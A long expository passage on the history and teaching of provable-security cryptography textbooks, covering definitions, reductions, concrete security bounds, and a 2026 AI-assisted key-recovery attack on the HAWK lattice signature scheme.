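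Other entries correct definitions. Two readers noticed that the definition of a pseudorandom function did not require its output length to be polynomially bounded or efficiently computable. Goldreich replied that the text never uses these conditions but that it would be a good idea to impose them. He calls another definition carelessly written and gives a better one, which he credits to Yehuda Lindell, a former student. One entry, which he says is not exactly an error, concerns a 2001 result by Boaz Barak, also a former student. Volume 1 contains several proofs that certain zero-knowledge protocols cannot exist, but the proofs apply only to simulators that run the verifier without looking at its code. Barak built a simulator that uses the code, and so obtained protocols that simulators of the other kind could not achieve.

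The basic definitions of computational indistinguishability and of semantic security against an eavesdropper appear on neither list. This is some evidence that they were stable by the time Goldreich printed them, although they were also the definitions that the most people had already checked. Definitions tend to be repaired when somebody uses them for a new purpose or writes out a proof that earlier authors had only sketched. A textbook author has to do both, which probably explains why so many of these problems were found in connection with this book. But not all readers see the repairs. In November 2008 Goldreich noted on the Volume 1 list that the correction printed in Volume 2 was also incorrect, and anyone who has only the printed volumes will still read in Volume 2 that enhanced permutations are enough.

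## The lecture notes of Goldwasser, Bellare and Rogaway

Other free cryptography texts were on the web in the late 1990s alongside Goldreich's fragments. Shafi Goldwasser and Mihir Bellare compiled a set of notes for a one-week course that they taught at MIT in the summer of 1996 and in nine later summers, the last in 2008. Bellare, who worked at the University of California, San Diego, was also writing notes with Rogaway, who taught at the Davis campus. The two had been graduate students together at MIT. Like Goldreich's text, both sets of notes begin with a definition and follow it with a construction and a reduction. But the Bellare–Rogaway notes start from different objects and state their results in numbers.

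### Who wrote what

*Lecture Notes on Cryptography* (Goldwasser and Bellare, 2001) merged notes from Goldwasser's course at MIT with notes from Bellare's in San Diego for the summer course. Goldwasser's part covered one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and public-key encryption. MIT students had written down much of it in class, and a teaching assistant edited it. In the July 2008 version, Goldwasser and Bellare (2008) credit the chapters on block ciphers, shared-key encryption, hash functions, message authentication and key distribution to notes that Bellare wrote with Rogaway. It is still easy to see where the two parts meet, because the chapter on shared-key encryption uses the chosen-plaintext game and the next one, on public-key encryption, goes back to polynomial indistinguishability and semantic security, which are closer to the terms of 1982.

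Bellare and Rogaway write in the preface to *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2003) that whoever is teaching the class "takes the token" and updates the notes a bit, which they admit has left lots of gaps. In November 2003 the document had more than 280 pages, but the chapter "The Asymptotic Approach" was still only a title.

Teachers elsewhere used both sets of notes. Around 2002, the main text for a University of Maryland course was Douglas Stinson's *Cryptography: Theory and Practice*. The course's reading list, *Textbooks and Suggested Readings*, warned that Stinson's book lacked some topics covered in class, so it added both sets of notes, along with Goldreich's fragments, which it called excellent but more advanced. Alexandra Boldyreva, one of the fifteen students whom Bellare and Rogaway thank for corrections, went on to teach at Georgia Tech. Her lecture slides, *Public-key encryption*,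 include whole passages pasted from the notes, with their page headers and broken cross-references.

Some of this material was very new. Bellare and Rogaway had proved their main result on message authentication with Joe Kilian in 1994, and had published their definition of shared-key encryption in 1997, the first year in the notes' copyright line. The notes therefore only partly fit Kuhn's account, in which a textbook records what a community has already accepted. The general method was fairly well established by then, but Bellare and Rogaway were also teaching definitions that they were still trying to get other researchers to use. Bellare's essay *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, which argues for their approach, shares sentences with the notes.

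### Block ciphers before one-way functions

Goldreich's course reaches encryption at lecture 16. Bellare and Rogaway cover block ciphers in chapter 2, pseudorandom functions in chapter 3 and shared-key encryption in chapter 4. They leave number theory until chapter 8, public-key encryption until chapter 10 and zero-knowledge proofs until chapter 14. They spend less than a page on pseudorandom generators, to which Goldreich gives five lectures. The Goldwasser–Bellare notes fall between the two, covering one-way functions and generators first and block ciphers in chapter 4.

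Goldreich wanted to assume as little as possible, so he began with one-way functions and built everything else from them. Bellare and Rogaway assume that engineers have already supplied good components. In their introduction, they describe a cryptographer as an engine for turning such components into protocols. They observe that attackers had broken many protocols but never convincingly broken good components such as RSA or DES, the American encryption standard of the time. A typical question for their students is how best to encrypt a large text file with DES, assuming that DES is secure.

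Students first have to say what "DES is secure" means. Cryptanalysts had traditionally judged a block cipher by how hard it was to find the key, which is as weak a test for ciphers as it is for encryption schemes. Goldwasser and Bellare give the example of a cipher on 256-bit blocks that encrypts the left half with AES and leaves the right half unchanged. They say the example only has to show that hiding the key does not make a cipher good, so it misses the point to object, as many people do, that nobody would design such a cipher. They want a single "master" property that covers all the natural uses of a block cipher, instead of a growing list of requirements.

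### Pseudorandom permutations

The notes define a block cipher as a family of functions. A function family is a map F that takes a key K and an input X and returns F(K, X), so each key selects one function, F_K. In a block cipher, every F_K is a permutation of the n-bit blocks. DES is a family of 2⁵⁶ permutations of the 64-bit blocks, a tiny fraction of all such permutations.

The master property is that a randomly chosen member of the family should look like a random permutation. The test is the distinguishing game from the earlier reduction, in which an adversary A sends blocks to a box and has to tell whether it contains the cipher or a random permutation. Informally, a block cipher is a pseudorandom permutation if every adversary with practical resources has a small advantage in this game. A stronger version of the game, which corresponds to a chosen-ciphertext attack, gives A a second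 box that computes the inverse.

A random permutation of 2¹²⁸ blocks is too large to write down, so the box can build it one answer at a time. It keeps a table and, for each new question, picks an answer at random from the blocks it has not used yet. Goldwasser and Bellare recommend that students think about random functions and permutations this way. They also warn that "random" describes how we chose the function, so a function that always returns zero is as likely to come up as any other.

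A pseudorandom function satisfies the same definition with a random function in place of the random permutation. A random function can give the same output for two different inputs, while a permutation cannot, so an adversary can ask questions about many different inputs and look for a repeated output. With n-bit blocks, repeats in a random function become likely at around 2^(n/2) questions, and from about that point the adversary can tell a block cipher from a random function. For DES this is 2³² blocks, or about 34 gigabytes of data.

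Students practise by breaking constructions. In one example, someone tries to double the output length of a good pseudorandom function F by defining G_K(x) as F_K(x) followed by F_K(x̄), where x̄ is x with every bit flipped. An adversary asks for G at all ones and at all zeros. The first half of one answer always equals the second half of the other, which would almost never happen with a random function. However good F is, the adversary's advantage is 1 − 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the output length of F.

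### Security as a number

The definition of a pseudorandom permutation assigns a number to each adversary but sets no threshold at which a cipher becomes secure. Goldwasser and Bellare admit that words like "small" and "practical" are not formal, and say they want to keep it this way because security in real life depends on the resources an attacker uses. They measure these resources by running time t, the number of questions q, and the total length of the questions. Running time includes the size of the adversary's program, so a huge built-in table counts toward it.

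The lecture notes tell students that every later definition will have the same two parts, an advantage and an experiment involving an adversary, and that only the experiment will change.

Nobody can prove that AES is a pseudorandom permutation, so the notes offer numerical conjectures. If T is the time for one encryption and c₁ and c₂ are modest constants, they suggest that for any adversary

Adv against DES ≤ c₁ · (t/T)/2⁵⁵ + c₂ · q/2⁴⁰
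Adv against AES ≤ c₁ · (t/T)/2¹²⁸ + c₂ · q/2¹²⁸

The first term covers adversaries that try keys one after another. For DES, the second term covers linear cryptanalysis, a statistical attack that needs a very large number of encrypted blocks. The lecture notes stress that these are guesses, and that few cryptanalysts had tried to distinguish DES or AES from random without looking for the key. But they say that if somebody succeeded, people should replace the cipher.

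### Authenticating a message

Encryption does not stop anyone from altering a message, so a sender may attach a short tag, called a message authentication code or MAC. The receiver, who shares a secret key with the sender, recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. In the security game, the adversary can request tags for any messages it chooses. It wins if it produces a valid tag for a message whose tag it never requested, and its advantage is the probability of winning.

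Goldwasser and Bellare begin with message authentication schemes that fail. The first cuts the message into blocks, applies a pseudorandom function F_K to each, and combines the results with exclusive-or to produce a tag. If a message consists of the same block twice, the two results cancel and the tag is all zeros, so an adversary can forge it without seeing any tagged messages. Numbering the blocks before applying F_K prevents this attack, but the adversary can still ask for the tags of three two-block messages, a₁a₂, a₁b₂ and b₁a₂, and combine them with exclusive-or. The contributions of a₁ and a₂ each appear twice and cancel, which leaves the tag of b₁b₂. Both attacks would work just as well if F_K were a truly random function, so improving F_K would not help.

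CBC-MAC, short for cipher block chaining MAC, was already a widely used standard. For a message of m blocks, M₁ to Mₘ, it works as follows:

1. Set C₀ to a block of zeros.
2. For each i from 1 to m, combine Cᵢ₋₁ with Mᵢ by exclusive-or and encrypt the result to get Cᵢ.
3. Output Cₘ as the tag.

The scheme is safe only if all the messages have the same length. Otherwise an adversary can ask for the tag T of a one-block message A, and the tag T′ of the two-block message AB. By the rule above, T′ is the encryption of T ⊕ B, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. T′ is therefore also the tag of the one-block message T ⊕ B, which the adversary can forge with certainty.

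### The CBC-MAC bound

In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) recalls that he and Bellare at first thought nobody could prove CBC-MAC secure. DES has a fixed size, so it has no security parameter that can grow, and "polynomial time" means nothing. Some adversary with a constant running time always breaks it. They then realised that these objections were true but irrelevant, because one can still turn a forger into an attack on the cipher and record how much advantage the reduction loses.

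The reduction runs the forger and computes every tag it requests by sending blocks to the box. It outputs 1 if the forger succeeds. If the box holds the cipher, this happens with exactly the forger's usual probability. If the box holds a random permutation, a forger can do little unless two of the intermediate blocks Cᵢ happen to coincide. About qm such blocks arise from q messages of m blocks each, which makes on the order of (qm)² pairs, and each pair coincides with a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. The theorem in the notes is that for every forger A there is an adversary B against the cipher, with about the same running time, such that

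Adv(A) ≤ Adv(B) + m²q²/2ⁿ⁻¹

The last term equals 2(qm)²/2ⁿ, the form Rogaway uses. The 2008 notes allow B only q + 1 questions to its box, which looks like a slip, since B must ask one question per block and so needs about m times as many.

Rogaway's example uses AES and a billion one-kilobyte messages. A kilobyte is 64 (2⁶) blocks and a billion is about 2³⁰, so qm is about 2³⁶ and the bound is 2 · 2⁷²/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵. A forger's chance of success therefore exceeds the insecurity of AES itself by at most about 3 in 10¹⁷.

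For DES, a kilobyte is 128 blocks, and the same calculation gives a bound of 2⁷⁵/2⁶⁴ = 2,048, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the bound below one in a million, we could authenticate only about 23,000 one-kilobyte messages with one key.

A useless bound does not prove that an attack exists, but the notes also describe one. The forger asks for the tags of q messages with different first blocks, random second blocks, and zeros everywhere else. Because the cipher is a permutation, two tags can match only if the chaining values were already equal after the second block. The forger then changes the second block of both messages in the same way, which preserves the match, asks for the tag of one new message, and uses it for the other. This succeeds with probability at least 0.3 · q(q − 1)/2ⁿ for any block cipher. With a 64-bit cipher and four billion messages, that lower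 bound is about 30 percent.

For AES and a billion messages, the attack succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁰, compared with the proven limit of 2⁻⁵⁵. Goldwasser and Bellare point out that most of the gap is a factor of m². Students taught this way learn to ask how close a proof comes to the best known attack.

### Asymptotic or concrete

Goldreich's definitions require the adversary's advantage to become negligible as a security parameter grows. Rogaway argues that this style did a lot to shape early research. Its founders came from complexity theory and kept that field's habit of treating all polynomials as equivalent. This gave them no reason to care whether a reduction loses a factor of ten or ten billion, so researchers studied broad relations between abstract objects and paid little attention to efficiency. Theorists also looked down on symmetric cryptography because most symmetric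 schemes, unlike public-key ones, have no natural security parameter. Practitioners and theorists increasingly ignored each other.

In the 2016 essay Rogaway adds that theorists sometimes worked on the reverse of the problem practitioners faced. Theorists worked hard to build a pseudorandom permutation, an idealised block cipher, from a one-way function. But the designers of Unix, who needed a one-way function to protect passwords, built one from a block cipher they already had. Bellare and Rogaway gave this "Unix one-way function" its own section in their notes. It also took fifteen years for anyone to adapt Goldwasser and Micali's definition to shared-key encryption, a delay Rogaway attributes mainly to lack of interest.

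He says that once concrete security caught on, theorem statements became more precise, new questions emerged, and symmetric cryptography gained scientific credibility. Even cryptanalysts stopped treating key recovery as the only convincing attack on a block cipher.

Rogaway helped invent the concrete approach, so he has a stake in this story. He also attributes the neglect to a culture at MIT and the main theory conferences that valued beauty above usefulness, and it is hard to tell how much came from that culture and how much from the form of the definitions. The asymptotic theorists had not ignored block ciphers completely. Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff had shown in 1985 how to build pseudorandom permutations from pseudorandom functions, and the definition in the notes is a concrete version of theirs. I think Rogaway's argument is most convincing for questions that an asymptotic theorem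 cannot express, such as how many messages one DES key can safely authenticate.

Rogaway concedes that people can almost always convert an asymptotic definition or theorem into a concrete one, and that the main ideas are the same in both. For CBC-MAC, if we let the block length n grow and keep q and m polynomial in n, then 2(qm)²/2ⁿ is negligible, so CBC-MAC is secure in Goldreich's sense whenever the cipher is. The game, the forger and the reduction all stay the same. But the asymptotic theorem would also be the same if the bound were (qm)²⁰/2ⁿ, and that bound guarantees nothing for a billion one-kilobyte messages under AES.

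## Katz and Lindell's Introduction to Modern Cryptography

In the mid-2000s, a teacher who wanted to begin with definitions could choose between Goldreich's two volumes, which are difficult for most undergraduates, and lecture notes with chapters missing. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell (2007) wrote *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* to fill this gap. It is separate from Bellare and Rogaway's notes of the same title. Katz found the flaw in Goldreich's appendix on non-interactive proofs, and Lindell, a former student, supplied the better definition that Goldreich printed among his corrections.

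In the preface, Katz and Lindell ask that students have already taken one course in algorithms and one in discrete mathematics, and estimate that the core of the book takes 30 to 35 hours to teach to undergraduates. Salil Vadhan and Alon Rosen tried the text out in an introductory course at Harvard. Katz and Lindell argue that rigour does not make their book harder than its competitors, because students who know exactly what a scheme should achieve can more easily see why its designers built it that way. On the book's website, Katz and Lindell list about eighty universities that use it, including Rogaway's campus at Davis.

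Katz and Lindell write in Goldreich's asymptotic style, but their order of topics is closer to Bellare and Rogaway's. After some historical ciphers and the one-time pad, students reach encryption in chapter 3, where the book assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Chapter 5 describes the block ciphers that engineers use as pseudorandom functions, and an optional chapter 6 builds pseudorandom functions from one-way functions. Computational indistinguishability, the central concept of Goldreich's course, comes at the end of that optional chapter under the heading "A Digression". Semantic security, the 1982 definition, is also optional, so a student could finish this course without meeting it, just as a student could finish Goldreich's without meeting the chosen-plaintext game.

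### Three principles

Katz and Lindell say that three principles separate modern cryptography from the older craft:

1. Work on any problem starts with a precise definition of what security means for it.
2. If a scheme's security depends on something unproven, its designers state that assumption precisely and assume as little as they can.
3. The designers prove that the scheme meets the definition if the assumption is true.

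Without a definition of security, designers can't tell when they have finished a scheme. A definition also lets an engineer building a larger system check whether a scheme gives enough protection for the purpose. The engineer may find that a weaker, faster scheme is enough.

A designer can satisfy the second principle trivially by assuming that the scheme itself is secure. This assumption is precise, and it reduces the proof to one line. Goldreich had objected that such an assumption might be impossible to satisfy. Katz and Lindell's objections are more practical. Researchers may have spent years trying to refute an old assumption, while nobody has tested one invented last month for a single scheme. A short statement about a mathematical problem is also easier to attack than a statement about a complicated scheme. When many schemes depend on the same kind of low-level assumption, designers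 can replace one instance that fails with another.

Proofs matter in cryptography because ordinary testing does not work. Most software runs well enough because its users are not trying to make it fail, but an attacker will search an encryption scheme for any weakness that breaks it. We learn very little about what a clever attacker could do with ciphertexts by checking that they decrypt correctly and look like nonsense.

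### Five answers to one question

Katz and Lindell have often asked students what it means for an encryption scheme to be secure. They report that the same answers tend to come up, often in the same order.

Students usually start by defining secure encryption as a scheme in which no adversary can find the secret key, but a scheme that sends every message unencrypted also meets that definition. When students protest that they didn't mean that, Katz and Lindell reply that this is the problem, because it is often hard to write down what one means.

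Next, students say that a scheme is secure if no adversary can find the message. A scheme that reveals 90 percent of every message and hides the rest meets this definition, because nobody can recover the whole message. But an employment contract is mostly standard text, and if the salary is in the part that the scheme reveals, encrypting the contract achieves nothing. Katz and Lindell say that some cryptography texts define security this way.

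Students then try to protect every character of the message. This would keep each digit of the salary secret, but a ciphertext could still reveal whether the salary is above or below $100,000.

The fourth answer is that the adversary should learn no meaningful information. This is nearly right, but "meaningful" needs a definition, and what counts as meaningful depends on the application. Programmers put encryption into general-purpose libraries, and other people use it for things its designer never considered, so Katz and Lindell conclude that a definition should be good enough for every possible application.

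The final answer therefore drops the word "meaningful" and requires that no adversary can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext. The salary, its first digit, and whether it exceeds $100,000 are all functions of the message, so this requirement covers them.

Taken literally, the fifth answer is too strict. Anyone can guess without the ciphertext that an employment contract contains the word "employee", and the ciphertext normally reveals the message's length. Goldreich's version of semantic security avoids both problems by requiring only that the ciphertext not help someone who already knows the length. Katz and Lindell call this answer right "when formulated properly" and leave the formulation to later chapters.

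Katz and Lindell spend about two pages on rejected definitions, which Kuhn would expect a textbook to leave out. They present these definitions almost entirely as students' first attempts. Readers learn why each one fails, but not which researchers once accepted it or how they might have defended it.

### A specified break and a specified power

Each of the five answers changes what counts as a break. A full definition must also specify the adversary's power, which includes what it may do, such as request encryptions, and how long it may compute. Katz and Lindell give all their definitions the same form: a scheme is secure for a task if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break. Like Goldreich, they assume nothing about how the adversary uses its power, a rule they call the "arbitrary adversary principle".

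A definition of this form can still describe the wrong situation. Engineers put some provably secure encryption schemes on smart cards, and attackers worked out the keys by measuring the electrical power the cards used while encrypting. The proofs were correct, but the adversary in the definition could not measure power. Katz and Lindell think the definition was useful even here, because it showed what had gone wrong. Designers could add power measurements to the game, or shield the card so that the original game applied.

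No proof can show that a definition matches the real world. Katz and Lindell compare this with Alan Turing's problem when he defined computation mathematically and had to persuade people that he had captured what they meant by the word. They adapt his three kinds of argument:

- The definition should imply the properties that people intuitively expect. This is only a minimum, since first intuitions usually lead to definitions that are too weak.
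- It helps if the definition is equivalent to, or stronger than, one that is older or easier to accept.
- The definition should rule out the attacks that people already know about.

Katz and Lindell add the test of time, which they consider perhaps the most important. The definition of secure encryption does well on the second test because semantic security and indistinguishability are equivalent. The smart cards show the weakness of checking a definition against known attacks, which is that the check can't cover attacks nobody has invented yet.

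### From eavesdropping to authenticated encryption

Students then meet a series of definitions of secure encryption. Each uses a game in which the adversary has to say which of its two messages the challenger encrypted. The games differ only in the adversary's power until the last, which adds a second way to win.

| Definition | What the adversary may do | A scheme that meets it but fails the next |
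|---|---|---|
| Security against an eavesdropper | See one ciphertext | G(k) ⊕ m |
| Chosen-plaintext security | Also have messages encrypted | (r, F_k(r) ⊕ m) |
| Chosen-ciphertext security | Also have ciphertexts decrypted, except the challenge | P_k(m followed by random bits) |
| Authenticated encryption | The same, and it also wins by producing a valid ciphertext for a new message | |

In the first scheme, G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches the key k to the length of the message m. A single ciphertext reveals nothing useful, but the mask G(k) is the same every time. Anyone who combines two ciphertexts with exclusive-or therefore cancels the mask and obtains the exclusive-or of the two messages.

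The second scheme is the one from the earlier block-cipher reduction, with a pseudorandom function F in place of the cipher. It uses a fresh r for each message, which solves that problem. But an adversary that can have ciphertexts decrypted wins every time. It submits a message of all zeros and a message of all ones, and receives the challenge ciphertext (r, s). It then flips the first bit of s and asks for the decryption of the result, which the rules allow because the ciphertext has changed. The answer is a one followed by zeros if the challenger encrypted the zeros, and a zero followed by ones if it encrypted the ones.

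This definition lets the adversary have almost anything decrypted, though authors have disagreed about exactly which requests to allow. Real servers sometimes give attackers a limited form of this ability. Some encryption schemes pad the last block of a message, and a server may report an error if the padding is wrong after decryption. An attacker can send altered ciphertexts, watch for the error, and gradually work out the whole message. Katz and Lindell added these padding-oracle attacks to the second edition.

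In the third scheme, P is a strong pseudorandom permutation, which looks random even to someone who can also run it backwards. Changing any part of a ciphertext scrambles the whole message, so altered ciphertexts reveal nothing about the original. But every string of the right length decrypts to some message, so anyone can send one and the receiver can't tell that it didn't come from the person who shares the key.

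Authenticated encryption prevents this too. The standard method is to encrypt the message with a chosen-plaintext-secure scheme and then compute a message authentication code on the ciphertext, using a second key. The receiver checks the tag first and rejects the ciphertext if the tag is wrong. If each ciphertext has only one valid tag, the adversary cannot make a new ciphertext that the receiver will accept. Its decryption requests then return only rejections and messages it already knew, so they give it no advantage over a chosen-plaintext attack.

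### A template for proofs

Katz and Lindell teach proofs by reduction as a routine that students can repeat. One of the main examples is the scheme (r, F_k(r) ⊕ m). Suppose r has n bits and an adversary A plays the chosen-plaintext game, seeing q encryptions besides the challenge. We want to bound the probability that A guesses correctly.

1. Replace F_k by a truly random function f. Nobody could use this version, but it is easy to analyse.
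2. Bound A's success against the imaginary version by counting. Let r* be the random string in the challenge. If r* appears in none of the other q encryptions, the mask f(r*) is a fresh random string and A can only guess. Each of the others has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of using r*. A therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + q/2ⁿ.
3. Build a distinguisher D between F_k and f that plays the challenger for A, just as in the block-cipher reduction.
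4. Compare the two cases. The difference between A's success probabilities against the real and imaginary schemes is D's advantage, δ. Against the real scheme, A therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + q/2ⁿ + δ.

In Katz and Lindell's asymptotic analysis, q/2ⁿ is negligible because q is at most polynomial in n, and δ is negligible by assumption. The proof also gives concrete numbers. With 2⁴⁰ encryptions (about a trillion) and a 128-bit r, the collision term is 2⁴⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁷. With a 64-bit r, it would be 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million.

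In step 2, the proof can ignore any repeated r that does not involve the challenge, because A learns nothing about the challenge message from it. Counting every repeat would give a weaker bound of 2⁻⁴⁹, since a trillion encryptions form about 2⁷⁹ pairs.

The term δ may also be larger than the collision term. If F is AES, a distinguisher can use the absence of repeated outputs to gain an advantage of about 2⁻⁴⁹ after 2⁴⁰ queries, so a proof that compares AES with a random function can't give a better bound than that. Comparing AES with a random permutation instead brings the extra term back to around 2⁻⁸⁷, so most of the loss comes from comparing AES with a random function.

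Students can use the same four steps on a different-looking problem. Suppose we authenticate an n-bit message m with the tag F_k(m). If we replace F_k with a random function, a forger has to guess the tag of a new message, and with n-bit tags it succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. Because a distinguisher can run the forger, putting F_k back raises this probability by at most δ, so no forger succeeds with probability above 1/2ⁿ + δ. Only the counting step has changed, and Kuhn thought students learn to see this kind of likeness between problems from exemplars.

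### Three editions

Katz and Lindell published a second edition in 2014 and a third in 2020. They mark some chapters and sections as optional, so we can see what they thought every beginner should learn and how this changed between editions.

| Topic | 2007 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext security | Core, chapter 3 | Core, chapter 3 | Core, chapter 3 |
| Building chosen-ciphertext-secure encryption | Optional, chapter 4 | Core, chapter 4 | Core, chapter 5 |
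| Combining secrecy and authentication | Optional, chapter 4 | Core, chapter 4 | Core, chapter 5 |
| Random-oracle model | Chapter 13, the last | Chapter 5 | Chapter 6 |
| One-way functions | Optional, chapter 6 | Optional, chapter 7 | Optional, chapter 8 |
| Post-quantum cryptography | No chapter | No chapter | Optional, chapter 14 |

From 2007 to 2020, the three principles stayed in the first chapter and the chosen-plaintext game in the third. The biggest change was in which definition students should treat as the normal goal. In 2007, they learned what chosen-ciphertext security was, but a teacher could skip the methods for achieving it. By 2020, chosen-ciphertext security and authenticated encryption had their own core chapter. Katz and Lindell already knew these definitions in 2007, so the change was in how much protection they thought an ordinary user of encryption needed.

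Katz and Lindell's decision to move the random-oracle model forward in the book is harder to interpret. A random-oracle proof treats a hash function, which condenses a message into a short string, as a truly random function that everyone can query. Real hash functions are not random, and all three editions have a section on whether the method is sound. Katz and Lindell moved the model "after much deliberation", because many standardised public-key schemes have no other proof and had ended up at the back of the book. The move is therefore better evidence of what engineers were using than of whether theorists had stopped worrying about the method.

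Most of the other additions are schemes in current use, such as the ChaCha20 cipher and version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The third edition also has an optional section on nonce-based encryption, which is close to the formulation Rogaway came to prefer over the one he had helped introduce. Its new chapter on post-quantum cryptography covers schemes meant to resist quantum computers. A large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so designers need new assumptions, but they can keep the old definitions of secure encryption and signatures and replace the ordinary adversary with a quantum one.

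### An assumption fails: HAWK in July 2026

HAWK was a candidate for a new American post-quantum digital signature standard. The holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain et al., 2025) defines security with a game like the one for message authentication codes, except that the adversary also receives the public key. The adversary wins if it produces a valid message-signature pair that it has not already received.

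HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A list of vectors describes a lattice if whole-number combinations of them reach every point. HAWK's secret key is such a list for the ordinary grid of points with whole-number coordinates. The public key gives only the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. This is enough to check signatures, but the designers hoped it was not enough to recover the vectors. An attacker has to find very short vectors in blocks of the lattice, which takes exponentially more computation as block size grows.

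Bos and colleagues also gave a reduction, proving that anyone who can forge signatures can solve the "one more shortest vector problem", in which one receives many short vectors and has to find another. The designers introduced the assumption that this problem is hard specifically for HAWK, and Katz and Lindell advise against new assumptions of this kind. Other researchers discovered a symmetry that made the original version trivial to solve, so the designers changed the problem to exclude such solutions. Bos and colleagues admit that efficient algorithms can solve the version implied by HAWK's actual parameters. They relied on the proof for confidence in the design and on their own study of possible attacks for confidence in the key sizes.

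The second kind of confidence was misplaced. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster way to recover the secret key. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Zygimantas Straznickas and Stephen Weis of Anthropic give the proof, a reduction in the attacker's favour that turns any method for finding shortest vectors in dimension n/2 + 1 into a method for recovering a HAWK-n key.

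| Version | Designers' estimated block size | Dimension in the new attack | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (for testing attacks) | 211 | 129 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The dimension in which the attacker has to find short vectors roughly halves, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as strong as its designers had thought. The exponent in the number of steps falls by less, from 150 to 108 for HAWK-512, but this still reduces the work by a factor of about four trillion. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in hours on a single server. The larger versions remain out of reach because nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

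The attack on HAWK disproved the judgement that nobody could recover a HAWK-512 key in much less than 2¹⁵⁰ steps. The reduction is still a correct theorem. The definition of a secure signature needed no change either, because anyone who has the secret key can sign a new message and win the game. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack and about a month after receiving it privately. They did not dispute that the attack counted as a break. On the scheme's website, *Hawk*, they explain that obvious repairs such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

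Katz and Lindell say that confidence in an assumption should grow as people examine it and fail to refute it. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, points out that the attack on HAWK used well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography. How long an assumption has survived may therefore be a poor guide to its strength unless we also know how hard people have tried to break it. These judgements are still changing. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattices behind two existing standards, although the standards remain secure.

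Stating the assumption precisely did make it easier to refute. According to Anthropic, earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but had left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry efficiently. It was also possible to determine the attack's scope. *Beyond LWE* traces the attack to the special algebraic structure of HAWK's lattices and finds that it does not apply to Falcon, a related signature scheme based on a different problem.

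The HAWK attack did not threaten the definition, because the definition already counts key recovery as a break. An attack that uses information the signature game doesn't give the adversary would be a better test, and HAWK had faced one of those too. Bos and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers attacked the signing software by measuring a device's power consumption, much as others had done with smart cards.

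## Boneh and Shoup's graduate course and Rosulek's Joy of Cryptography

Anyone starting a cryptography textbook in the 2010s could take the definitions of secure encryption as settled and work on how to write them down and how to teach the proofs. Dan Boneh of Stanford and the cryptographer Victor Shoup did this for graduate students, and Mike Rosulek of Oregon State University did it for undergraduates. Both texts are free online. They differ mainly in notation, and the notation affects which proofs a beginner finds easy and whether a computer can check them.

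Boneh and Shoup put a draft of *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* online in 2015 and have revised it since. Version 0.6, from January 2023, seems to be the latest (Boneh and Shoup, 2023). In the preface, they promise a single framework for proofs that readers can apply to constructions the book doesn't cover. They follow each security theorem with a short "proof idea", so beginners can skip the full proof on a first reading. They put the finer points of some definitions in separate sections that beginners can also skip.

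### Attack games

Boneh and Shoup state each security definition as an "attack game" between a challenger and an adversary. For the simplest kind of encryption there are two versions of the game, Experiment 0 and Experiment 1. In Experiment b:

1. The adversary sends the challenger two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
2. The challenger picks a random key, encrypts m_b, and sends back the ciphertext.
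3. The adversary outputs 0 or 1.

The challenger tosses no coin, because the number of the experiment already determines which message it encrypts. If W_b is the event that the adversary outputs 1 in Experiment b, its advantage is

|Pr[W₀] − Pr[W₁]|

Boneh and Shoup call a cipher semantically secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage in this game. Goldreich calls this condition indistinguishability of encryptions. He uses "semantic security", a term from 1982, for a different definition, which he proves equivalent.

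They also use the version with a coin, where they measure success as the distance between the probability of a correct guess and one half. They don't double this distance, so the result is half the advantage in the two-experiment form.

The same form works for other definitions. For a pseudorandom generator G, the challenger sends G(s) for a random seed s in one experiment and a truly random string of the same length in the other. For attacks with a clear condition for success, such as forging a message authentication code, Boneh and Shoup use a single experiment and define the advantage as the probability that the adversary succeeds.

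### A definition as two programs

In *The Joy of Cryptography*, Rosulek (2021) states every security definition as a comparison between two libraries, which are small collections of subroutines that other programs can call. The two libraries have the same interface but different code. The adversary is any program that calls one of them, and the scheme is secure if no such program can distinguish between the two.

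The opening chapter of the new edition, *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, introduces this with the one-time pad, which combines an n-bit message M with an n-bit key K by exclusive-or. The victim's side of the attack is one subroutine, where the arrow means "pick at random, with all values equally likely":

```
attack(M):
    K ← {0,1}ⁿ
    C := K ⊕ M
    return C
```

A reader can see from the code what the adversary may do. It chooses M and receives C. It never sees K, which exists only inside the subroutine, and it can't make M depend on K, because the subroutine picks K after receiving M. Rosulek then compares this subroutine with another:

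```
attack(M):
    C ← {0,1}ⁿ
    return C
```

For any message M and any ciphertext C, exactly one key, K = M ⊕ C, turns M into C. The first subroutine therefore returns each C with probability 1/2ⁿ, just like the second. Since the second ignores M, the ciphertext can't reveal anything about the message.

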